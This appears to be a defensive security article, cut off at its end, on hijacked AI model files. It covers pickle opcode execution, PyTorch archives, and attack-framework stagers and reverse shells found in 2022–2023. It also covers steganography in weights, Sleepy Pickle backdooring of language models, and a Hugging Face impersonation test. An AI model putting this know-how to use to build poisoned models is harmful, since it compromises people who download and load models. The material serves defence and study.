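# Malware delivered through AI model files: reverse shells, Cobalt Strike and Metasploit stagers

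## How loading a model file can run a program

A hijacked model is an AI model file, or an online repository holding one, that somebody has altered so that loading or using it runs an attacker's program, called the payload. The payload is usually ordinary malware of the kind criminals also send as email attachments. It may steal passwords, mine cryptocurrency or give the attacker control of the machine. The known cases date from 2022 to November 2026. The people at risk are those who download models that others have made.

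The attack surprises newcomers because a language model or an image classifier consists largely of a very long list of numbers, which they don't expect to open a network connection. The danger comes from how some file formats store everything else, especially pickle, the serialization format built into Python. A pickle file is a list of instructions, some of which call functions. How easy hijacked models are to make and to detect depends a good deal on how pickle works.

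### What a model file holds and where people get one

A neural network is made of layers of artificial neurons. Each neuron multiplies its inputs by a set of weights, adds a constant (its bias) and applies a simple function to the result. Training sets the weights and biases, and saving a model mostly means writing them to disk as tensors, which are large multidimensional arrays of numbers. In *Weaponizing ML Models with Ransomware*, Wickens, Janus and Bonner (2022) of HiddenLayer, an AI security company, put the weights and biases of ResNet18, a small image classifier, at about 44 MB. Large language models take up thousands of times as much space.

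A model file has to record which layer each tensor belongs to, what shape it has, and how many bytes each number occupies, because the numbers are useless without this information. The file may also carry metadata, such as the name of the model's design or the settings it needs. Plain text is enough for all of this, and the safetensors format works that way, storing the numbers and a description of their layout with no instructions to run. But many machine-learning libraries were developed in Python, and their developers saved the whole model with pickle, Python's existing and convenient way to save almost anything.

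Serialization turns objects in memory into a file. When a user loads a model, deserialization turns that file back into objects.

Few users train the models they load, because training costs too much. Instead, they download a finished model from a hub, a website where anyone can publish one. The largest hub, Hugging Face, held more than 1.8 million models when Kellas, Li and colleagues (2025) studied it for *PICKLEBALL*. The user picks a repository, installs the library named in its documentation, and writes a short program that loads the model. Often a single line of code both downloads the file and deserializes it, so the user has no natural point at which to inspect the file first.

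Kellas and colleagues also measured how much of this traffic involves pickle. At ten points over about two years, the last in March 2025, they examined the Hugging Face repositories with at least 1,000 downloads a month. By the end, 44.9% of them contained a pickle model, and 29 of the hundred most downloaded models were available only as pickle. Repositories containing at least one pickle file drew over 2.1 billion downloads a month. Actual exposure was lower, because some 1.7 billion of those downloads went to repositories that also offered a safetensors copy, and a user may have fetched only that. More than 400 million downloads a month went to repositories without a safetensors copy. The data is more than a year and a half old, but pickle downloads were rising when the measurements ended.

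### Pickle as a small programming language

In the comments to their reference list of pickle instructions, Python's developers describe a pickle as a program for a virtual machine. Each instruction is an opcode, and the pickle machine, which is software inside Python, carries them out. The machine has a stack, a pile of objects that opcodes add to and remove from at the top, and a memo, a numbered store for objects that the file will need again. It runs each opcode once, in order, and when it reaches STOP it returns the object on top of the stack.

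Pickle is very limited for a programming language, with no loops, conditions or arithmetic. *Never a dill moment* (Trail of Bits, 2021), an early warning to people who share models, traces the pickle machine through a harmless example in which it rebuilds a short list containing a number, a character and a small dictionary. The machine pushes an empty list onto its stack, then the number and the character, then an empty dictionary with its key and value. It adds the key and value to the dictionary, adds the number, the character and the dictionary to the list, and stops.

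The danger comes from how pickle handles objects that have no opcode of their own. Numbers, strings and lists have opcodes, but tensors from machine-learning libraries and other types that programmers define do not. Pickle lets the file call a function to rebuild these objects, using two kinds of opcode.

After GLOBAL, the file gives the name of a Python module (a file or package of Python code) and the name of a function or class inside that module. The machine imports the module, finds the function or class, and pushes it onto the stack. STACK_GLOBAL, a later addition, does the same job but takes the two names from the stack. Someone inspecting the file can read the names directly after GLOBAL, but with STACK_GLOBAL they have to work out which two strings will be on top of the stack when it runs.

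REDUCE takes a function and a tuple (a fixed list) of arguments off the top of the stack, calls the function with those arguments, and pushes the result onto the stack.

*MALICE IN CHAINS*, by Janus, Bonner and Wickens, counts about 70 opcodes in the pickle machine and identifies four that permit code execution: GLOBAL, STACK_GLOBAL, REDUCE and INST, an old opcode that also imports by name. Trail of Bits pointed out that even an import without a call carries some risk, since Python runs a module's top-level code the first time it imports the module.

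The name REDUCE comes from `__reduce__`, a method that a class can define to control how Python saves its objects. According to Python's *pickle* documentation, the method normally returns a tuple of two to six items. The first is a function that recreates the object, the second holds the function's arguments, and the rest are optional. When a program saves the object, Python calls `__reduce__` and writes the function's name and arguments into the file, followed by a REDUCE opcode. When another program loads the file, the pickle machine calls the function with those arguments. For a legitimate tensor, the function rebuilds the tensor, but the format doesn't require this. By default, the machine will import any function named in the file and call it with any arguments stored there.

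The one real restriction is that pickle stores functions and classes by name only, without their code, so an attacker cannot simply pack a new function into a pickle. *Dangerous Pickles* (Sangaline, 2017) describes a class that printed a message whenever Python restored one of its objects. It worked on a machine that already had the class, but loading the file anywhere else produced an error. The restriction is weak, because every Python installation comes with functions that run a string as Python code or pass it to the operating system as a command. The attacker can therefore store code in the pickle as a string.

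Up to version 2.2, Python refused to call functions while loading a pickle unless someone had marked them as safe. The developers removed the check in version 2.3. According to Sangaline, they reasoned that nobody had done the extensive audit needed to show that the check worked, that bugs already made it easy to bypass, and that users were better off knowing the format was insecure. The documentation has warned against loading untrusted pickles ever since.

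### A pickle that prints a word

As a harmless example, suppose a pickle holds instructions to call Python's `print` function, which displays text, on the word "hello". The table shows the stack after each opcode, with the top on the right.

| Opcode | What the pickle machine does | Stack afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| PROTO 2 | Reads the version of the pickle format | (empty) |
| GLOBAL, with the names of Python's built-in module and of `print` | Imports the module and pushes the function | `print` |
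| BINUNICODE, with the text "hello" | Pushes the text | `print`, "hello" |
| TUPLE1 | Wraps the top item in a one-item tuple | `print`, ("hello",) |
| REDUCE | Removes both items, calls `print` on "hello", pushes the result | None |
| STOP | Removes the top item and returns it as the loaded object | (empty) |

The word appears on the screen at REDUCE, while the file is still loading. The program loading the file then receives None, Python's placeholder for "no value", because `print` returns nothing. With STACK_GLOBAL, the table would have two more rows at the start, one for each name, but the outcome would be the same.

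The machine would have gone through the same steps if the function had been one that starts other programs or deletes files, rather than `print`.

A defender can read the opcodes in this example without running them by using `pickletools`, a Python module that lists them. Python also has a command that displays a pickle's contents, but it loads the file to do so, which would run the payload in a hostile file. The documentation recommends `pickletools` for this reason. A static scanner, a tool that inspects a model file without loading it, uses the same kind of listing to find the functions that the file names and compare them with a list.

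A function call in a model file does not show whether the file is malicious, because legitimate models regularly use the GLOBAL and REDUCE opcodes. When Wickens and colleagues ran Fickling, an analysis tool from Trail of Bits, on an unmodified PyTorch model, it warned that the routine calls that rebuild tensors could execute arbitrary code. A scanner therefore has to determine which functions are acceptable, which is much harder than detecting an opcode.

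### Where the pickle sits in a PyTorch file

PyTorch is the library behind most of the pickle files on model hubs. Its users save models with `torch.save` and load them with `torch.load`, usually under names that end in .pt or .pth. Such a file looks like a single object but has been an ordinary ZIP archive since version 1.6. PyTorch's *Serialization semantics* (2026) sets out the contents, which come down to this:

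```
checkpoint.pth
├── data.pkl     a pickle: names, shapes, calls that rebuild each tensor
├── byteorder    the order in which the saving machine stored its bytes
├── data/        the numbers themselves, in separate files
└── version      a version number
```

The tensor data in `data/` makes up nearly all of the file and cannot run by itself. The much smaller pickle, `data.pkl`, contains the calls that rebuild the tensors. An attacker can make a program run when the file is loaded by changing only the pickle, leaving every weight unchanged.

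Janus and colleagues demonstrated the result on ResNet18. They added a call at the start of `data.pkl`, using the same opcodes as the table above except for three that copy items to the memo. The call was to a function that runs text as Python code, and the text printed "hello". When they loaded the file, the greeting appeared first, and then the model's weights loaded intact. If the payload had done something less visible, a user would have had a working image classifier and no reason to suspect it.

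PyTorch loads a model and runs it in separate steps. Its developers recommend saving only a model's "state dict", a table that pairs each tensor's name with its values, without the Python object around it. To use the model again, the user calls `torch.load` to read the table from the file, then `load_state_dict` to copy the values into an empty network, and then gives the network some input. The pickle machine finishes running during `torch.load`, so a payload in the file runs even if someone loads the file only to see how many layers the model has.

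Loading a file that is meant to hold only weights can still run code, because a state dict is a Python object and PyTorch saves it with pickle. Restricting which functions the unpickler may call reduces this risk, and `torch.load` has done this by default since PyTorch 2.6.

### From the load to an operator's control

Taking over a computer requires several programs, not just the one function call it takes to print a word. *From .pth to p0wned*, by researchers at the security company Rapid7, describes an infection with most of the parts that recur in other cases.

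The researchers found an account on Hugging Face with several .pth files. Two of them were 495 bytes long and a third was 1,583 bytes. ResNet18's weights are roughly 90,000 times the size of the smaller files, so these files were not real models. Each contained a pickle that passed a command to the shell, the program that runs typed commands. In the two smallest files, the command downloaded a script from the attacker's server and ran it immediately, without saving it to disk. The script checked what kind of processor the machine had, downloaded a matching 2.8 MB Linux program and started it.

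A stager is a small first program that only fetches and starts a larger one. In this infection, the line of text and the script did that job together. A stager suits a pickle because it fits into a short string, and the attacker can later replace the larger program without changing the file on the hub. Someone who reads the pickle can see where the next program comes from but not what it does. In the third file, the attacker put the script inside the pickle and kept the larger program on the same Hugging Face account, so the download came from a site that a company working with AI can hardly block.

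The larger program was the implant, which stays on a compromised machine and carries out the attacker's commands. Rapid7 also describes it as a remote access trojan (RAT), malware that gives an attacker lasting control. When the researchers ran it, it tried to connect to a command-and-control (C2) server, the attacker's machine that sends those commands. The traffic went through Cloudflare Tunnel, a relay service that hid the server's address. Implants generally start the connection themselves because firewalls tend to block incoming connections and allow outgoing ones.

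VShell, an attack framework, was at the other end. An attack framework supplies the implant, the server software and the operator's interface, so the attacker does not have to write them. Developers build these frameworks for red teams, which companies pay to test their defences by breaking in, but criminals use them too. VShell's implants run on Windows, Linux and macOS and let an operator execute commands and move files. Better-known frameworks include Metasploit, Mythic, Sliver and Cobalt Strike, whose implant is called Beacon. The choice of framework affects detection, because defenders have studied the popular ones for years and may recognise their programs or traffic even when the model file is new to them.

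Rapid7 reports no victims of these files, and Hugging Face was already showing a warning beside them when the researchers looked. The case shows a complete attack chain up to the point where an operator could have taken control, but it is weaker evidence of how often people are tricked into loading such files.

Many payloads simply open a reverse shell, a connection from the victim's machine to the attacker's through which the attacker types commands. It is called "reverse" because in an ordinary remote session the user connects to the computer they want to control, whereas here that computer connects out to the attacker. A reverse shell needs only a few lines of Python, with no second download or framework. It is also cruder, because the connection may end when the program that loaded the model ends, unless the attacker first installs something that lasts.

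Whichever route the payload takes, it starts with the rights of the person or service that loaded the model. Those rights can give it access to private data, other models and passwords for cloud accounts on a researcher's workstation, but may give it access to almost nothing on a well-isolated machine. Trail of Bits' later article *Exploiting ML models with pickle file attacks* makes this point. Although it is easy to get code to run in a pickle attack, the attacker does not know in advance where it will run, and isolation, limited privileges or a block on outgoing traffic can keep it from doing serious harm.

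### Other ways for a model to bring code

Kellas and colleagues write that almost all the malicious models found so far on Hugging Face used pickle. Other parts of a model can also carry code.

Keras, another neural network library, lets a model include a Lambda layer, which can be any Python function the author chooses, and the saved file can contain that function in compiled form. A repository may also hold Python files alongside the weights, and some libraries will download and run them if the user turns on an option such as `trust_remote_code`. Language models often come with a chat template, a small script that turns a conversation into the text the model reads. GGUF, the usual format for running these models on one's own computer, stores the template in the same file as the weights.

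For a few formats, it is less clear whether loading a file can run code. In 2022 Wickens and colleagues listed ONNX, an exchange format that many libraries can read, among the formats that can. In later slides, the same three researchers reported no code execution in ONNX "so far", only a weakness that can expose files outside the model's own folder. They also found that models in TensorFlow's SavedModel format cannot normally run arbitrary code but can read and write files, which may let an attacker overwrite a program that the system will start later. Kellas and colleagues knew of no real attack through either format.

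### Backdoors and the other "model hijacking"

Hijacked models are easy to confuse with models that have a backdoor in their weights. To make a backdoor, an attacker trains the model, or tampers with its training, so that a particular trigger in the input produces an output the attacker chose. For example, a classifier might recognise every road sign correctly except those with a certain sticker. The harm comes through the model's answers, and the file may contain only numbers. A scanner that looks for dangerous function calls will then find none, and converting the file to safetensors won't remove the backdoor, because it is in the weights. A hijacked model can give faultless answers, because its payload is unrelated to them.

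An attacker can combine the two. The later Trail of Bits article describes Sleepy Pickle, whose payload runs on loading but then alters the model in memory and leaves the rest of the computer alone. In one demonstration, the altered model was GPT-2-XL, an early language model, and it output the claim that drinking bleach cures the flu. In another, the model recorded its users' private data and output it when a secret word appeared in the input. Sleepy Pickle reaches the victim as a reverse shell would, through an extra call in a pickle, so a scanner has the same chance of catching it in the file. After loading, there is much less to find, because the attack needs no C2 server and no new program on disk. It harms the people who rely on the model's answers.

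The term "model hijacking" can also cause confusion, because Salem, Backes and Zhang (2021) used "model hijacking attack" for a different attack. In theirs, the adversary slips poisoned examples into the data on which someone else trains a model. The trained model does its intended job but also performs a second task without its owner's knowledge, so the owner may be held responsible for a service they never meant to offer. This attack requires a way into the training data and doesn't run a program on anyone's machine. To hijack a model file, an attacker needs only a finished model and the ability to publish an altered copy.

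## The first known samples: Cobalt Strike, Mythic and Metasploit stagers in 2022

In early December 2022, Wickens and colleagues at HiddenLayer showed that loading an altered image classifier could start ransomware on a test machine. Several people then asked the company whether it had seen attackers do anything similar. Two weeks later, HiddenLayer's *Pickle Files* (2022) described three malicious pickles uploaded to public repositories that year, but did not name the repositories.

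| Appeared | HiddenLayer's label | Program inside | Disguise | What others had seen at the server's address |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2022 | Cobalt Strike stager | 64-bit Cobalt Strike stager | Text encoding | Contact from other Cobalt Strike stagers, and a Beacon available for download |
| July 2022 | Mythic stager | 32-bit Cobalt Strike stager | Text encoding | Signs of a Mythic server |
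| Mid-November 2022 | Metasploit stager | 64-bit Metasploit stager | The name favicon.ico, encryption and arithmetic | A Cobalt Strike server, as late as October 2022 |

The label on the July file is confusing because it comes from the server the file contacts, while the program inside belongs to a different framework.

### From unpickling to shellcode in memory

All three files work like the pickle that printed a word. The pickle machine imports `exec`, a built-in Python function that runs text as code, and calls it on one long string from the file. The string is a Python script that starts shellcode, a short piece of machine code that can run from wherever it is loaded in memory.

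The script decodes the shellcode, which is the stager, and then uses ctypes, a standard Python library, to call Windows functions. It allocates a block of executable memory, copies the shellcode there, and starts a new thread (a separate line of execution inside the same program) at the first byte. The stager is never saved to disk as its own program file, and a user who looked at the list of running programs would see only Python. The script fails on Linux and macOS, which don't have these Windows functions.

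The January and July files are only lightly disguised. Both store their shellcode as ordinary letters and digits, which defeats a simple search for known machine code, but an analyst can decode it in seconds. Both stagers also label their web requests as coming from Internet Explorer, version 9 in January and version 7 in July. These browsers were long out of date by 2022, and HiddenLayer calls the January label unique, so a defender could search network logs for it.

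The November file is more elaborate. The name favicon.ico is normally used for the small icon that a browser shows beside a website's title. The script first checks whether it can reach Baidu, the Chinese search engine, and if it can't, it waits a minute and tries again. This check would stop the payload from running on an analyst's machine with no internet access, though that may not have been its purpose. Once it has a connection, the script decrypts the code that loads the shellcode, and uses simple arithmetic to recover the shellcode itself from a very large integer.

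The encryption key is in the script, so an analyst who opens the file can read everything. The encryption mainly hides the names of the Windows functions from tools that search for them. It also makes the script depend on a cryptography library that does not come with Python, and without that library the script stops with an error before doing anything.

### Linking the files to attackers' servers

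Each of these files has a fixed address in its shellcode for the stager to contact. The address reliably indicates where the program would connect, but it is weak evidence of who wrote it, because people rent servers and an address can pass from one customer to the next. The analysts therefore looked up what others had seen at each address.

The January address appeared in several threat-intelligence feeds, the lists of suspicious addresses and files that security companies compile and share. Other Cobalt Strike stagers had contacted it. At some point it had hosted a Beacon, Cobalt Strike's implant, whose watermark HiddenLayer links to "many cybercriminal groups", including TrickBot/SmokeLoader, Nobelium and APT29.

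A Cobalt Strike watermark is, in principle, a serial number that leads to a customer. According to Cobalt Strike's *License Authorization Files*, the watermark is officially called the Customer ID, is four bytes long and belongs to a licence key. Since version 3.9, the software has written the number into the stagers and implants it generates. Investigators collect these numbers from incidents. Intel 471's *Look how many cybercriminals love Cobalt Strike*, for example, gives the watermark from a ransomware operation by a group that used TrickBot, a banking trojan.

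The watermark in a pirated copy of Cobalt Strike does not reliably identify a customer. Hu (2022), in *Mining data from Cobalt Strike beacons*, described a collection of 128,340 Beacon records from 2018 to 2022 and explained that cracked copies usually carry a fixed watermark, shared by everybody who uses the copy. A known-bad watermark suggests that the operator is not a paying penetration tester, but it does not identify a particular group. The Beacons in intrusions that Hu's team had investigated carried such watermarks. Gen Digital's *Decoding Cobalt Strike understanding payloads* gives the same warning about attribution.

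The names linked to the January watermark fit this explanation. TrickBot and SmokeLoader are criminal malware, whereas Nobelium and APT29 are two names for one espionage group that Western governments attribute to Russian intelligence. That group and the criminals behind the malware are unlikely to have shared a licence but could easily have used the same pirated copy. Even a genuine licence would not have shown that the operator was legitimate, since Hu reports that the Conti ransomware gang spent $60,000 to get one.

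A rare watermark is a better clue. *Rare Watermark Links Cobalt Strike 4.10 Team Servers to Ongoing Suspicious Activity* describes how researchers at Hunt, a company that scans for attackers' servers, connected a cluster of machines using a watermark that their scans had found at only five other internet addresses.

The January evidence is also incomplete. The watermark came from a Beacon once hosted at the address, and a different customer of the hosting company could have put that Beacon there. Recent stagers also carry the watermark, in their last four bytes. Comparing those bytes in the pickle's shellcode with the Beacon's watermark might have resolved the question, but HiddenLayer reports no such comparison.

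The July address came from a different kind of search. In its *Mythic Case Study*, Team Cymru, a company that tracks malicious infrastructure, counted 76 Mythic servers on the open internet, about 2% of the attack-framework servers it could see. Around 90% of them still had the default settings. Some operators who had changed the settings seemed to copy the result from one machine to another, which could be traced through the E-Tag, a label in the header of a web server's reply. The label identifies the current version of a page, so that a browser can check whether its stored copy is out of date. Two servers that send the same label are probably serving the same page.

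In June 2022 a researcher posted a picture of a Mythic login page with an image reading "Botleggers Club" in place of the usual logo. In leaked internal messages, members of the Conti gang used that name for a control panel that managed infected machines and delivered malware called BazarLoader. Team Cymru searched for other servers with the same E-Tag and listed six addresses, including the one the July pickle contacts.

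The match is good evidence that the six servers were set up alike, and stronger than a match on default settings, because the image was unusual. It is much weaker evidence of crime. Team Cymru had only low confidence in the link to criminals and put a question mark after BazarLoader's name in the heading. It also traced another Mythic operator that was probably a red team, but added that looking like a red team could itself be a false flag. HiddenLayer is less cautious and writes that Mythic had been seen spreading BazarLoader.

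Headers of this kind are good evidence of what software a server is running but poor evidence of its operator's intentions. Censys' *AdaptixC2* (2026) makes the same point about a newer framework, whose servers can be identified by a header containing the framework's name. In June 2026 the company was tracking 217 machines running it and considered some of them almost certainly authorised red-team equipment.

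Even so, the July file contains Cobalt Strike shellcode, not a Mythic stager. The operators changed their servers after the picture appeared in June, and only one address still sent the telltale E-Tag when Team Cymru wrote. By July the server may have been running Cobalt Strike instead of Mythic, or both. The Metasploit stager in the November file is similarly mismatched, because it contacts a server known for Cobalt Strike.

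HiddenLayer argues that the history of the three addresses makes legitimate research or red-teaming unlikely. The argument is reasonable for the January file, because a licensed tester would not need a pirated Beacon. It is weaker for the other two files, because trackers find these servers by the software they run, and red teams run the same software as criminals.

### Whether these were hijacked models

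Nothing in the three files resembles a model, although the title of the December article presents pickle files as a new way to attack through machine-learning models. The published opcode listings run from the first instruction to STOP and contain only one function call, to `exec`, and no instruction that rebuilds a tensor. A program that loaded one of these files would at best receive None, as in the `print` example.

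The January and July scripts start the shellcode and then wait for it to finish, with no time limit, so the load would seem to hang for as long as the stager or its implant kept running. An attack would have been more likely to fool a data scientist if it had let a working model load afterwards, as Wickens and colleagues did with ResNet18.

Another problem with the July file is that its shellcode is 32-bit. The shellcode runs inside the Python process that loads the pickle, so that process must also be 32-bit, but Wickens and colleagues note that PyTorch and TensorFlow don't run on 32-bit systems. Loading the file with `torch.load` would therefore probably have crashed Python without running the stager.

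The name of the November file suggests a website. Browsers request favicon.ico all the time, so one more request attracts no attention. An attacker might have written a small program that downloads the supposed icon and unpickles it, so antivirus software would find no shellcode in the program itself. Or the attacker might have meant the pickle for a web application that unpickles data from its users. Attacks on ordinary Python software through pickle are much older than model hubs. In *Backdooring Pickles*, a talk at the hacker conference DEF CON, ColdwaterQ (2022) referred to a presentation on the subject from eleven years earlier.

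These files were malicious pickles, but calling them hijacked models requires guessing how they were meant to be used. HiddenLayer concedes that it lacked the context to be sure they were used in real attacks, yet maintains that they prove adversaries were exploring this way of delivering malware. The files do prove that people were launching attack-framework stagers from pickles by January 2022. It is unclear whether those people had AI models in mind.

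### Mythic's pickle wrapper

The connection between attack frameworks and AI models is clearer in Mythic's own code. According to HiddenLayer, in August 2022 Mythic introduced a wrapper that puts an implant into a pickled machine-learning model. A wrapper is a module that packs a finished implant inside another kind of file.

This mattered because Mythic is free and easy to extend. Securelist's *Post-exploitation frameworks* describes how an operator can add new implants and communication channels while the system is running, and Team Cymru considers the ready-made parts simple enough for people with modest skills. With the wrapper, Mythic users could also produce hijacked models without knowing anything about opcodes.

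The technique was already public. Trail of Bits had released Fickling, a tool that can both inspect pickles and insert code into them, in March 2021. On 12 August 2022 ColdwaterQ, a security engineer at Nvidia, showed the DEF CON audience how to add a backdoor to any pickled object, using machine-learning models as the example. The wrapper came out the same month, which may be a coincidence.

HiddenLayer infers that some penetration testers already saw models as a way to break into a company, and the wrapper is good evidence for that. But the wrapper doesn't explain the three pickles, because the July file appeared a month before it and all three carry stagers from other frameworks.

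### Two reverse shells with private addresses

HiddenLayer's next article on the subject, *Machine Learning Threat Roundup* (February 2023), describes two unmistakably malicious PyTorch files that someone in Taiwan uploaded to VirusTotal on 17 November 2022. VirusTotal is a website that checks an uploaded file with dozens of antivirus engines and shows which of them flag it.

Each file is 57.53 KB and contains a tiny neural network with two layers and 7,176 weights and biases. The layers have the same names and shapes in both files, but the weights differ. In each file, `data.pkl` has the usual calls for rebuilding tensors and one extra call, which passes the operating system a command that opens a reverse shell on Linux or macOS. The files fit the definition of a hijacked model because they contain real tensors and an added payload.

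The two reverse shells also look like somebody's experiment. One connects back to the computer it runs on, and the other connects to a private address, which machines outside the local network cannot reach. The same person uploaded both files less than six minutes apart, and the two commands are identical except for the address. This would fit a developer who first tried the file on one computer and then on two. The filename is rs_dnn_dict.pt, which HiddenLayer reads as "reverse shell deep neural network dictionary", and someone trying to deceive users would probably not name the payload in the filename.

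The analysts think red-teaming is the most likely explanation, but they don't rule out a targeted attack, because an attacker could use tunnelling software to relay the connection from the private address. That attacker would already need to control a machine on the victim's network or, for the other file, the victim's own computer. The attacker would then be using the hijacked model to spread further rather than to gain initial access.

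Fickling and similar tools usually add a call at the beginning or end of an existing pickle. Here the added call is in the middle, and the analysts suspected that the file's author had modified PyTorch's source code. But in their listing, the call supplies the value of a dictionary entry named "ignore", next to the entries for the tensors. The author may simply have added that entry to the dictionary and then saved it in the ordinary way. Either way, a scanner that looked only at the two ends of a pickle would miss the call.

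### A message in the seventh layer

The February article also covers a more unusual 1.66 MB file, which has one PyTorch model nested inside another. It was uploaded to VirusTotal on 4 February 2023, apparently from Singapore.

When someone loads the file, the pickle machine runs a short script through `exec`. The script reopens the file and loads the inner model, which begins at a fixed distance from the end. It then extracts 378 bytes from the weights of the seventh layer. These bytes are a compiled Python program, which the script writes to disk and runs. The program displays two messages on a Linux desktop, telling users that their computer is compromised and that they should check their files properly next time.

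The message was probably a stand-in, since displaying it would hardly justify this much effort. The program was originally named "benign.py", and its author had compiled it about half an hour before the upload. The inner model still contained folder names from the author's computer, including "deep-stego" and "gen-test". The script works only if the file is still called model.pt and is in the folder from which Python is running, which is safe to assume only on the developer's machine. HiddenLayer concludes that a researcher or an attacker was testing whether antivirus software would detect the file, and notes that the author could easily replace the message with something harmful.

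No engine on VirusTotal flagged the nested model or either of the reverse-shell models. Missing the nested model is easier to excuse, since the program at the end of the chain did no damage. But the reverse shells were not hidden. The command is in `data.pkl` as readable text, right after the name of the function that runs it, and would look suspicious to almost any analyst. The engines seem to have barely checked what a pickle does when it loads. HiddenLayer says its own commercial scanner detects all three files, but gives no VirusTotal results for the three stagers it described in December.

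### Hiding malware in the weights

The "stego" in the folder name is short for steganography, which means hiding one message inside another. Weights are a good place to hide data because they are usually more precise than the model needs. A typical weight occupies 32 bits, or four bytes. The first bit gives the sign, the next eight (the exponent) set the rough size of the number, and the other 23 (the mantissa) refine it. Small changes to a mantissa barely affect the model's answers.

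Some time before the nested model appeared, Wang, Liu and Cui (2021) described in *EvilModel* how to hide malware in a model's weights. They replaced the last three bytes of a weight with malware and restricted the first byte to a fixed set of values, which kept the number small. They tested the method on a 178 MB version of AlexNet, an older image classifier, which they had trained to recognise clothing. One of its layers has 4,096 neurons with 4,096 weights each, so at three bytes per weight, a single neuron can hold 12 KB of malware.

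The researchers could overwrite 2,285 of the neurons, enough for 26.8 MB of malware, before accuracy fell by more than one percentage point. In another run, they froze the overwritten layer and retrained the rest of the network once. They could then overwrite more than 3,150 neurons within the same accuracy limit, enough for 36.9 MB. Small models could hold much less. Embedding 3.4 MB of malware in the 13.55 MB MobileNet cut its accuracy from 71.9% to 39.7%, and embedding 7.1 MB made it useless.

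Wang and colleagues also uploaded some of the altered models to VirusTotal, where 58 antivirus engines detected nothing. The eight malware samples in their capacity tests were well known, and between 32 and 67 engines had flagged each sample when it was scanned outside a model. The embedding method split each sample into groups of three bytes and put a byte from the original weight before each group, which removed every sequence the engines could recognise.

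The script in the nested model from 2023 also takes three bytes from each weight, so the 378-byte program occupies only 126 weights.

The ransomware demonstration by Wickens and colleagues changed each weight far less, because it used only the three lowest bits of each weight in ResNet18. The largest layer has 2,359,296 weights and can hold 884.7 kB at that rate, or 2.4 MB with eight bits per weight. In their example, even setting all eight bits changed a weight of −0.0078125 by only about 0.0000002. *Steganographic Capacity of Deep Learning Models* (2023) also overwrites only the lowest bits, across all the weights of a layer, and reports that every model it considers can hold a significant amount of data.

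### Why hidden bytes need a trigger

Malware stored in a model's weights can't run by itself. PyTorch reads the weights as numbers and multiplies them by the model's inputs, so the processor never executes them as instructions, even if the bytes would form a working program when put together. Other code has to find the bytes, assemble them in the right order and start the resulting program.

Wang and colleagues' design relies on a "receiver", a program that they assume is already running on the target. The receiver downloads the altered model or waits for a regular update to deliver it. It then extracts the malware, checks it against a stored fingerprint and runs it. An attacker with a receiver in place has already broken into the machine, so EvilModel is a way to send large programs to a compromised computer without attracting attention. Someone who only downloaded and used the model would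 not be harmed by it.

StegoNet, a 2020 project that hid malware in weights by four other methods, also needed a trigger to start the malware. *Stegomalware* (2021), a survey of the field, lists StegoNet's triggers as the "logits trigger", "rank trigger" and "fine-tuned rank trigger". Logits are the raw scores that a classifier gives to each possible answer, so these designs still need a program that reads the model's output and starts the malware when a particular output appears.

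Wickens and colleagues used pickle as the trigger. They hid a script containing the ransomware in the weights, then separately inserted a call into `data.pkl`. When a user loaded the model, the added code checked each tensor for a payload with a valid fingerprint as PyTorch rebuilt it. When it found one, it ran the script, which loaded a Quantum ransomware sample straight into memory. The nested model does much the same with a simpler script.

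Defenders do better to look for the code that launches a hidden payload than for the payload itself. Wickens and colleagues tried to detect hidden payloads by measuring how random the low bits of the weights were. This worked only for plain scripts, which are less random than normal weights, while encrypted payloads looked almost the same as normal weights. The researchers recommended scanning for code execution instead, because a pickle has to call a function that runs code whether it unpacks a hidden program or contains an undisguised reverse shell.

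Without that call, the hidden bytes do nothing. If someone copied the altered weights into a safetensors file, every byte of the ransomware would be preserved, but nothing in the file would start it. Wang and colleagues point out that fine-tuning, pruning or compressing a model changes its weights, and a program with some of its bytes changed will usually no longer run.

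## A penetration test that put a Sliver implant in Keras models

In 2023, Adrian Wood, also known as threlfall, registered other companies' names on Hugging Face, let their employees join, and used Keras models to install an implant from Sliver, an open-source attack framework. Wood was a professional tester on the red team at Dropbox, the file-storage company. Because he gave talks about the attack afterwards, it is much better documented than the files from 2022. Nobody has explained how those files were meant to reach a victim.

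MITRE's *ATLAS* (2020), a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems, lists the case as AML.CS0027, "Organization Confusion on Hugging Face". It classifies the case as an "exercise" rather than an "incident" and dates it 23 August 2023. The tests must have taken place earlier, since the linked write-up came out on 8 August. Wood also spoke about the work at DEF CON that month.

### What Wood had permission to do

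In *Confused Learning*, a 2024 ITSPmagazine interview, Wood said he had taken the names of Dropbox and "some other companies in Bug Bounty". Dropbox had presumably agreed to this, since Wood worked on its red team. In a bug bounty programme, a company pays outsiders who report security flaws, as long as they follow its rules. Wood earned several bounties with this technique, which suggests the companies accepted what he had done. He has not named them, so outsiders can't check whether their rules allowed him to pose as them or run an implant on their networks.

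Wood limited who could receive the implant. *You sound … confused*, the slides for his DEF CON talk, describes a server that sent it only to internet addresses belonging to a target. Anyone else who loaded the model would still run the attacker's script, but the script would not receive the implant. This restriction would also hide the implant from an analyst who tested the model on an outside network.

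### Employees who joined a false organization

On Hugging Face, an organization is a shared account through which several people can publish models. Wood found that any user could create one under any unclaimed name, whatever their email address. Hugging Face gave a "verified" badge to organizations whose members' email addresses matched the company's web domain. Wood's organizations lacked the badge, but as far as he could tell, this didn't change how people behaved.

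He had wanted the names only to make his own models look credible. Then engineers from the companies found the organizations and asked to join, as Dark Reading's *ML Model Repositories* also reports. He let them in and gave them permission to upload. As the owner, he could read and change everything they uploaded, including private models.

An attacker who doesn't want to wait can send email invitations. Wood's follow-up article, *Practicalities of Malicious Models* (2024), points out that these come from Hugging Face, so they look official.

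In this test, employees brought their own models to the attacker. Their colleagues would have had good reason to trust such a model, since their own team had made it and perhaps already used it. An attacker who impersonates someone on a download site usually has to publish a file and hope that somebody picks it, as in typosquatting, where the file's name looks like a trusted one.

A name on a hub shows only that somebody registered it. The verification badge is a weak safeguard because people easily overlook its absence and, according to the security company Protect AI, a program that downloads a model cannot check whether the organization is verified. Unit 42, Palo Alto Networks' research team, warned that an attacker can re-register an abandoned name and recreate the old path to a model. A system that fetches the model by name alone would then download the attacker's version.

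Wood's main proposals are therefore about accounts. Hugging Face could require anyone who registers a company's name to have a matching email address, and could send invitations in the name of the user who made them. Companies can register their own names before someone else does, as many already do with web domains similar to their own.

### Who loaded the altered model

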